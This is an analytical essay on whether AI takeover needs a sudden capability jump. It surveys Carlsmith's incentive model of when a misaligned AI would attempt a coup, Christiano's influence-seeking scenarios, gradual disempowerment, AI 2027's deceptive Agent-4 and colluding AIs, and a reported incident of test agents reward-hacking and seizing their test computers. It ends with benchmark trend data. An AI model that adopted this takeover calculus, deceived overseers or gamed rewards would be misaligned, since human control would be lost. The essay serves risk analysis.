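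The obvious test is to offer an AI a fake opportunity to take over and see whether it takes it. This should work on weak systems, but a convincing fake of a chance to take over the world is difficult to build, and a system capable of the real thing would be the hardest to fool. This difficulty doesn't show that safety methods will fail when it matters. One response is that the situations before and after an AI can take over differ, but may be similar in the relevant respects, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether an AI's good behaviour also carries over depends on the particular training methods, so analogies can't settle the question.

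If one company's AI attempted a coup and failed, other companies would learn something about their own systems. But advanced systems are so expensive that there may be only a few distinct ones to study, and findings about one may not apply to another. Trustworthy AIs could also help defend against a takeover. Collier argued that no fixed level of intelligence makes a system able to take over the world, because its success also depends on who is resisting it and with what. Another critic, commenting on an essay called *The Problem*, argued similarly that several years with AIs of about human ability would leave the world crucially different by the time a superintelligence arrived.

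In the model, this means subtracting defence from capability. If defences improve by half a point a month, the odds become even in month 120 instead of month 60, and the dangerous stretch lasts 40 months instead of 20. If defences improve by a full point a month, the odds never rise. But this works only if the defending AIs are on people's side. If companies train them all the same way and they share a hidden fault, adding more of them strengthens the attack.

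One commenter on Harms's post rejected the idea of a critical try. The commenter expected successive waves of AIs to each take a little more control, rather than a single system taking over, and thought people could correct the faults of one wave before releasing the next. Another commenter replied that the point of no return might then come long before anyone noticed a takeover. If so, the critical try would be just as hard to survive and harder to recognise.

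### An AI that might lose

The model shows when a coup could succeed, but not when an AI would attempt one. Before the book appeared, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had noted that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many routes. If so, the details of an AI's motives hardly matter. Any AI that cares about the future and wants even slightly more control over it has a reason to take over, because it has almost nothing to lose by doing so.

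Carlsmith sorted the conditions for a deliberate takeover into three groups. The AI must be able to make plans and carry them out, it must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to be worthwhile, and its incentives must favour trying. Those incentives depend on how good success would be for the AI, how bad failure would be, how good its best peaceful alternative is, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, and how likely it is to succeed. All five factors matter unless success is nearly certain, in which case the badness of failure stops mattering.

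Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 points to an AI and a failed one is worth nothing. If we ignore for now any dislike it has of the methods, the AI should try only if its percentage chance of success is higher than the points it would get from cooperating. The table combines this rule with the S-curve above, assuming that each AI tries as soon as the odds are good enough.

| Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed | First attempt | Chance that the attempt fails |
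|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | Month 50 | 88% |
| 60 points | 60% | Month 63 | 35% |
| 95 points | 95% | Month 75 | 5% |

An AI that gains little from cooperating tries to take over early and probably fails publicly. One that gains more from cooperating waits another two years, but gives almost no warning when it does act. Treating AIs well, or paying them, therefore delays an attempt but leaves people with less evidence of the danger. But if cooperation becomes worth at least as much to the AI as a takeover, it never tries.

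An AI's dislike of the methods needed for a takeover can also delay or prevent an attempt. Suppose that deceiving and harming people would lose the AI 20 points whether or not it won. The AI in the middle row would then need an 80% chance of success and would wait until month 67. The most contented AI would never try, because even certain success would give it only 80 points, compared with 95 for cooperating.

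Carlsmith warned that an AI's learned aversion to lying or hacking offers less protection as the AI gains more ways to take over. Even a rough aversion may be enough to stop it if only a few plans could work and all of them involve obvious lying or hacking. But an AI that can choose among a hundred plans may find one that misleads people without quite counting as a lie.

The value of cooperating can also change, and MacAskill and Bensinger disagreed about how risk affects it. MacAskill suggested that a misaligned AI might dislike gambling and prefer a guaranteed payment to a coup that could fail. Bensinger answered that leaving people in charge is also a gamble, because they might build another AI that threatens the first. An AI that expects people to replace it has little to gain from cooperating, which moves it towards the top row of the table, where it makes an early attempt that probably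 fails. But if it expects its successors to share its goals, it can leave the attempt to them. Evidence about how AIs regard their successors would therefore be very useful, and people could start collecting it from systems far too weak to take over.

At the top of the S-curve, where a takeover attempt is nearly certain to succeed, the classic argument applies again. Carlsmith accepted that AIs this capable may well be built eventually, but argued that the weaker ones before them could help a great deal with alignment research, computer security and perhaps cooperation between governments. This help is a large part of what people would lose in a sudden jump. With gradual progress, they would have months or years with AIs that are capable enough to be useful but would probably fail if they attempted a takeover.

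### Possible, likely or nearly certain

Gradual progress does little to show that takeover is impossible. The odds of takeover in the model reach 98% without a single jump, and better defence is what keeps them down. Collier raised a doubt unrelated to speed, that taking over the world may require things intelligence alone can't supply, such as biological knowledge that comes only from long series of real experiments. Biologists Collier consulted were very sceptical of the bioengineering in stories like Sable's. But this suggests that a superintelligence would need more time or help, and an AI that people have put to work in laboratories would have both.

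Gradual progress should change people's estimates of how *likely* takeover is, by an amount that depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. A decade would leave time for failed attempts, new methods and laws. If the period lasts two months, there is time for little more than an emergency shutdown, and a smooth takeoff would differ little in practice from a sudden one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a largely sympathetic survey of the reviews, expects something close to the short version, with people ignoring plenty of clear warnings before they get one real chance. Harms also thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, even if progress is relatively slow. That judgement depends on how people and companies will behave and how hard alignment is, so gradual progress does not refute it.

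The claim that takeover is nearly certain is much harder to defend. Harms conceded, in reply to Collier's comment, that the book does not show it. Harms added that saying the book is only about the alignment techniques of 2025 would be no defence, because the outcome depends on how good people are at alignment when someone first builds a superintelligence, and nobody can know that exactly. Mowshowitz also considers Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, called the first two parts of the book the best available introduction to the risk for a general audience, but was not persuaded of its thesis because it leaves out counterarguments that Shlegeris thinks crucial.

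Near-certainty about an AI takeover is hard to justify when several things could prevent it. Alignment methods might be good enough, defences might keep pace, AIs might prefer cooperating, or governments might stop development in time. If each of these had a 10% chance of preventing a takeover and they were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 66%. They are probably not independent, because a reckless race between companies would make all four less likely. But even if they always succeeded or failed together, the chance of takeover could not be higher than 90%. Anyone who is 95% sure of takeover has to show that each of them has less than a 5% chance of preventing it. A leap from harmless to unstoppable would rule out most of them at once, since there would be no time to improve defences, strike deals or pass laws. If AI improves gradually, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rule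 out each one separately.

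## What would a takeover without a sudden jump look like?

Several writers describe how all these protections could fail while AI improves at a steady or gradually increasing pace. Their scenarios differ in speed, how many AIs take part, and whether any AI intends to take over.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expected companies and governments to be using AI throughout society before things went wrong. He rejected the stereotype of a single malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly dominates everyone, and told his story in two parts.

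The first part starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime. If a police force uses an AI to lower reported crime, the AI can try a huge number of methods, and some of the most effective will hide crimes or discourage people from reporting them. Christiano expected the same in business and politics. Investors would see their shares rise while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was changing the world.

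People would notice the problems at first, and would choose better measures or ban the worst methods. But as the systems grew more complicated, this work would become too hard for people, so they would hand it to AIs with measurable targets of their own. Reformers would sense that something was wrong without being able to say what, partly because people would in fact be getting richer for a while. Any country that restrained its AIs would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". This part of the scenario doesn't require any AI to want power for itself, and he thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

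In the second part of Christiano's scenario, some of the AIs want influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and an AI that wants influence has a good reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. If people favour AIs that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he found it very plausible that it would by default. He also saw a reason for hope, which is that training changes a system gradually, so the system might arrive at roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to benefit from this strategy.

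In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a bang", an influence-seeking AI would behave well for as long as people could recover from its misbehaviour. Some failures would be visible, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, and people would deal with them. Christiano pointed out that this could backfire, because people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to fund a thorough solution. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack would knock out some automated systems, others would fail or stop cooperating, and people would be unable to restore control.

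A takeover can be sudden even if AI capability improves gradually. Suppose a country hands 50 of its 1,000 essential services to AI each year and could run 300 of them by hand in an emergency. After six years it could just survive every AI failing at once, but after seven it could not. The AIs may be hardly any better in the seventh year than in the sixth, but an AI that had been waiting for a chance to take over would now have one. A real threshold would be less clear-cut and would probably come sooner, since people forget how to run services they no longer run.

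Christiano also imagined a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They would panic and try to respond, but they would have to act through the same automated institutions.

### Losing influence without anyone seizing it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that requires neither a sudden jump nor influence-seeking AIs. People lose influence through many small handovers to AI, with no coordinated bid for power. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

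People earn money by working, and firms make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI does the work, that link weakens. A firm that makes its AIs wait for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire, which makes it harder for people to take the work back later.

States now get much of their revenue from taxing their citizens' labour. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. AIs that write, make art and keep people company would influence which ideas spread, and governments could use them to shape what people believe. The paper stresses that these changes reinforce one another. For instance, voters might try to protect people's place in the economy, but firms that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that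 profit on lobbying and persuasion. Past regimes that treated people terribly still needed people to keep them running, which limited how far they could go, and enough automation would remove that limit.

A gradual takeover could feel pleasant for a long time. Suppose consumer spending makes up 70% of an economy and grows 3% a year, while the rest, increasingly run by AIs for AIs, grows 25% a year. These growth rates are invented, but consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy. After 20 years, people would be spending 81% more, but their share of the economy would have fallen to less than 5%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

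Holding only a small share of the economy doesn't by itself mean losing control. Members of a parliament earn a negligible part of national income and still decide how to tax the rest. The argument therefore depends on the political step, in which whoever holds the new wealth captures or outmanoeuvres the state. That step is harder to establish than the economic one.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, offers terms for the difference between these stories and the older ones. A decisive risk is an overt catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller, connected harms that weaken society until some event sets off a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies loss of control of this kind as unintentional, caused by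 many AIs, and non-linear, meaning that the damage can be out of proportion to the trigger. A country might repair a failed power grid within a week in normal times, but not if forged messages had already destroyed people's trust in official instructions and cyberattacks had emptied the banks. Such a collapse would be a takeover only if AI systems ended up in control.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both sets of ideas, notes that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a large assumption for Kulveit and colleagues, because if AI stalled while firms and governments still needed people for a third of their work, people would keep a good deal of leverage. Their scenario requires AIs that compete with people at nearly everything, though not an AI far beyond human level.

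### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published a much faster scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. They say in their summary that they drew on trend extrapolations and war games, among other things. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AIs to help build the next. By autumn 2027, its algorithms are improving about fifty times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. China has stolen an earlier model and is close behind.

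OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, has been deceiving them about its alignment research. A committee has to decide whether to stop using it. In one ending, the committee slows down, and a small group of people keeps control of AI. In the other, the committee keeps using Agent-4 for fear of losing to China, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. The American government comes to rely on the successor for advice, including on its arms race with China. Eventually the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty and design a new AI together to enforce it. Both governments wrongly believe that the new AI serves them, when it serves the two AIs that designed it. In 2030, when robots can do everything the AIs need, the new AI kills almost everyone.

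Each model in the story is a quick but recognisable step up from the one before. The takeover works because the AIs are persuasive and each government fears the other more than it fears its own AI. In some versions of the forecast, its writers expected the real events to take longer, but they now think it likely that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027.

The ending resembles the bargain among several AIs that Yudkowsky suggested in 2008, and Hanson's doubt about whether the AIs could trust each other enough applies to it too. One reason to think they could is that there may be very few of them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. A million copies of one model are unlikely to check one another as a million people would.

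### What Christiano thinks now

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually. He is still the best-known defender of that view and has become one of the most alarmed people in the field.

When Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, in September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Two months later, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover within a year looked more like 10% than 1%, and he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In a public lecture in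 Toronto, included in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip. He calls these figures subjective and has no quantitative model behind any of them.

One of Christiano's arguments assumes only that AI progress continues, and another assumes that it accelerates. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told the Toronto audience that four more years like those since 2018 could produce billions of AIs that outperform the best humans at everything. He saw no evidence that progress would slow before then. A takeover within a year would require AI to speed up progress by automating AI research. Christiano thinks the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic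 progress than the nine years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months.

Even this might not count as a discontinuity. If nine years' progress took six months and all of it arrived in a single model at the end, it would be a jump of eight and a half years by AI Impacts' formula, short of the group's ten-year threshold. Christiano said "more" than nine years, so the jump could exceed ten, but releasing several models along the way would divide it into smaller steps.

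The takeover Christiano fears would begin inside an AI company. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises it as a swarm of AI agents that gains control of the company, copies itself out, spreads through the internet's infrastructure in billions of copies and overthrows the American government. The first step is modelled on a real incident from 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security cheated to get a better score, attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, and ended up controlling the computers that ran their test. Christiano thinks this followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. In both cases the AIs are pursuing the high score that training rewards, so they could attempt a takeover without hating anyone.

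It is uncertain how far such an incident would grow. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz suspects many people doubt it would keep growing. He thinks it could, since an AI that has seized its own grading system has something to protect. But he also lists ways it might end harmlessly, such as the AI collecting its reward and losing interest, or people noticing while they could still reverse the damage. Confusion would help AIs that were already acting against a government. Christiano argued in his second lecture that they could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the culprit was an AI, a company or the government itself, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

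This scenario differs greatly from the "whimper" Christiano described in 2019. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, the world economy would still be growing at roughly its usual pace, without the earlier acceleration he expected in 2018. But he had already written in 2019 that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the stereotypical AI catastrophe, with the same problems arising within one laboratory instead of across the world. His new position is therefore good evidence that someone can expect smooth progress and still be very worried. It is weaker evidence on whether *slow* progress is dangerous, because the biggest change in his view is how quickly he expects things to happen.

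Others expect a slower course. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil told Patel he saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

### Would people correct course?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-developed case that people would have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish improving AI methods from building useful products and from getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve quickly, but organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work as well as replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to transform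 the economy, with more and more people employed to supervise it.

They also deny that intelligence automatically brings power. In their view, an AI gets access to important systems only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. So an AI that interpreted its instructions disastrously would fail early, on tasks where failure does little harm, and nobody would give it access to more important systems.

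This is a strong reply to stories about an AI that is merely clumsy. It works less well against Christiano's influence-seekers, whose good record would be evidence of ability but only weak evidence of good intentions. Slow adoption also gives little protection at the start of Christiano's 2026 scenario, because AI companies adopt their own tools almost immediately. It would help later, because a swarm that controlled a company's computers would have a much harder time overpowering a government if the world had few robots, automated factories or automated weapons.

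The objection to the slow scenarios depends on whether people would have an incentive to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues expect many people to notice what is happening, but think each firm and country would have a reason not to be the one that holds back. Governments have handled some slow problems better than others. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. Governments also signed a climate change treaty in 1992, but yearly emissions are far higher now. The ozone problem was easier because a few companies made the gases and could switch to substitutes. Almost every firm would lose something by giving up AI labour, which looks more like the climate problem. But laws can protect human decisions even when that is less efficient. Many countries still use juries, although professional judges would be quicker.

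Another objection is that rival AIs would hold each other back. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debates the podcast host Prakash Narayanan (not the computer scientist), who calls AI a "multiplayer game". Prakash Narayanan argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market will keep any one AI from dominating. He puts the chance of doom at exactly zero, which is far more certainty than this argument can support. Competition might well stop a single AI from dominating, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* competition is what displaces people.

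### Is a slow loss of influence a takeover?

People in the field don't agree on what losing control means. In November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, said publicly that he worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In one of the replies Mowshowitz quotes, someone asked what would follow if people had already lost control three months earlier. In another, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for extinction, and others for something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

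Christiano's definition of takeover is stricter. AI systems must be pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them must be as powerless as a single person trying to stop the American military. The first condition excludes a world in which automated institutions drift away from what people want but no AI pursues goals of its own, even though such a world might be just as bad to live in.

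In the slow scenarios, people agree to most of the handovers, but the result can still be against their wishes, just as someone can willingly take out a hundred small loans without wanting to go bankrupt. A better test for a takeover is whether people could take their influence back if they decided to. As long as they can, they are only dependent on AI. A slow loss of influence to AIs with their own goals becomes a takeover, in every sense that matters, when people can no longer reverse it. They may not know whether they can until they try.

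The table compares the scenarios by what they need. "Hostile intent" means that some AIs knowingly work against people, for whatever reason.

| Scenario | Sudden jump in capability | Speed | One dominant AI | Hostile intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano 2019, whimper | No | Years or longer | No | No |
| Christiano 2019, bang | No, though the final breakdown is sudden | Years, then a rapid collapse | No | Yes |
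| Gradual disempowerment | No | Can be slow | No | No |
| Accumulative risk | No, though the trigger may be sudden | Can be slow | No | No |
| *AI 2027*, takeover ending | No | Months to superintelligence, about three years to the end | No, two rivals make a deal | Yes |
| Christiano 2026 | No, but a strong feedback loop | Months | One company's AIs could be enough | Yes, in pursuit of reward |

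## Has AI capability so far risen smoothly or in jumps?

A takeover may not require a sudden jump in capability, but such a jump could still happen, and the history of technology gives a rough idea of how often they occur. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, choosing technologies whose progress seemed likely to have been abrupt, such as the cotton gin and the atomic bomb. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, but many of those trends were so irregular that a departure from them meant little. Only ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once.

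These figures are an upper limit, because the researchers chose cases where they expected jumps. They found only about one clear hundred-year jump per trend per thousand years. At that rate, a particular measure of AI would have about a 1% chance of such a jump in any decade. Across fifty independent measures, the chance of at least one in a decade would be about 40%, so a jump on one measure would not be very surprising. AI Impacts calls the base rate extremely low and has found no convincing argument that AI is an exception, though it regards the question as open.

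### Where the big jumps came from

Some of the ten events discussed in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) were strange projects that nobody had wanted before. One was the German army's Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles into the air in the First World War, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but it was inaccurate and mainly useful for frightening Parisians. Nuclear weapons and a record-breaking superconductor of 1987 relied on newly discovered physics.

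The most instructive cases for AI are those where steady improvement reached a threshold. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when Alcock and Brown flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts measures this as a jump of 351 years of progress at the previous rate. But aeroplanes had been improving for sixteen years. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, and if it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and later improvements in speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until an aeroplane could fly the whole distance.

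Long-range missiles are an even clearer example. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can only go far if it starts fast. To cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, it must reach about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, however gradually rockets had improved. Grace points out that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this.

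Many technologies changed pace, with or without a jump. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the discovery of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. After the printing press, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. A change of pace can matter more than a jump in the long run, but AI Impacts' count of jumps doesn't include changes of pace.

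The survey included two AI trends. The best chess program's performance jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007, but never by ten years' worth. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, did not produce a ten-year jump in accuracy either, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. AlexNet suggests that an advance can be important without being sudden, as does penicillin, which produced no ten-year jump in the decline of American deaths from syphilis.

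### One score for many tests

Nobody can follow AI progress for long on a single test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, notes that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. The method, item response theory, also underlies some school examinations. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

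chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model one unit better has a 73% chance, and one three units better has a 95% chance. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. We can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

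The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, shows the record rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, an average of about 14 points a year. At that pace, a model would have to beat the record by about 140 points to make a ten-year jump. That is nearly three times the rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2, and no AI model has come close to it.

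The record score among models without step-by-step reasoning has risen in small steps. Epoch AI lists records of 128.8 in May 2024, 130.0 in June, 132.7 in September, 134.3 in October, 135.2 in December and 135.8 in February 2025. The largest step is 2.7 points, or about two months' progress at the average pace. The steps are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's range for the December model is 124 to 137.

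### The faster trend from 2024

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025, and the record rose by a further 20 points over the next year. Between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, it had risen by an average of 12 points a year. These figures shift slightly whenever Epoch AI recalculates the index.

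Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the 2024 change was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that shoots up to infinity, and checked which best predicted the later part. It did this for the ECI and three other measures: an index of mathematics tests, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that a model completes half the time.

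Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started somewhat higher and then improved two to three times as fast. So there was a small jump as well as an acceleration, and both coincided with an identifiable change in how companies build AI.

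WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on these conditions in recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models on vast numbers of problems. Progress may have accelerated less in work that is harder to check.

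Measurement error also limits what a single model's result can show. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Time horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, so that range covers 16 months of progress. A model could be half a year ahead of trend without this test detecting it.

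### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a recent jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic measures its models with its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. In the system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line through the scores of eight earlier models, which rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it, or less than a month of progress.

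The size of the apparent speedup depends heavily on which model is taken as its start. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's models went from gaining 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it began with Opus 4.6, the new pace was 67.4 points a year. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after Opus 4.6, and a line through two points so close together is almost useless for predicting the next year.

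Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered several explanations for the result. It might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals. Anthropic's Mythos Preview might also be an unusually large model, since it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. AI might be learning general planning skills that help with tasks of every length, or it might already be making researchers much more productive. Todd favoured the first three explanations. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to research that people did without much help from AI.

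Opus 4.7 fits the explanation based on size, because it is a smaller model and landed almost exactly where the old trend predicted. If Anthropic had found a way to improve all its models faster, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the trend too. However, it was released too soon to show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research.

The technology writer Ramez Naam proposed the catching-up explanation. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, on which Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not for the field as a whole. Earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's, and this one was narrowly ahead. The conversion is questionable because, as a summary called *Epoch AI* explains, Anthropic's index relies on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, few of which link its scores to the public ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that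 the comparison was meaningful. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought it was, but still considered Mythos Preview a break in trend, because a company whose models have stopped underperforming should be expected to do better from then on.

Naam's objection matters because a jump by Anthropic has different consequences from a jump in AI as a whole. When a follower catches up, the best AI in the world may be no better than people expected, and the lead that any one company could exploit gets smaller. A five-month gain is far smaller than the jumps in AI Impacts' survey, but it was enough to take Anthropic from behind its main rival to slightly ahead.

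Later results make a single step less likely. In November 2026, METR published an assessment that covered Anthropic's public models and its unreleased ones, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Globaia reports METR's estimate that capability rose by about 15 AECI points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research explains most of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could still fit a one-off step at Mythos Preview followed by the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

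At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models get about eleven months ahead of the old trend in a year. That lead is roughly twice the size of the Mythos Preview jump, but it builds up over a year and several models.

Part of the speed-up may still be Anthropic catching up with other companies. When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. The lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind in 2025, but too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more cautions from METR. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison.

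### Ahead at breaking in, less clearly at finding the door

A model can also jump more on one skill than it does overall. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index that mostly measures how well models build exploits, code that takes advantage of a known weakness. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

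Some observers had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Another reason was that both models scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests, so those tests couldn't show how far apart the models were. The gap became clear only once researchers had harder tests.

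Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at *finding* weaknesses. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for vulnerabilities, so the increase partly reflects more searching. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. An AI's practical effect can therefore jump because people suddenly use it far more, even if its skill has risen much less.

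### How steady progress produces a leap

Scores on individual tests have risen much more steeply than the indices. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When it launched in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

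The formula behind the capabilities indices shows why these rises don't have to involve a break. If all the problems in a test are about equally hard and ability rises at a constant rate, the score follows an S-curve. A score that starts at 5% and reaches 97.6% after 14 months, as on Tier 4, would pass 18% after three months, 48% after six and 79% after nine. The middle of the curve is steep because the problems are similar in difficulty. If they ranged from trivial to nearly impossible, the same progress would produce a much gentler slope.

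Test designers also tend to choose problems that current models can't solve, since a test that models already pass is of little use. Scores on new tests therefore start near zero, often just before they rise steeply. An index that combines many tests rises more smoothly because the tests become solvable at different times.

Tasks with many steps can produce a leap in another way. If a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it, the chance of success is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the tenth power. The table assumes that mistakes are independent and that the AI can't correct them.

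| Reliability per step | Success on ten steps | Success on a hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

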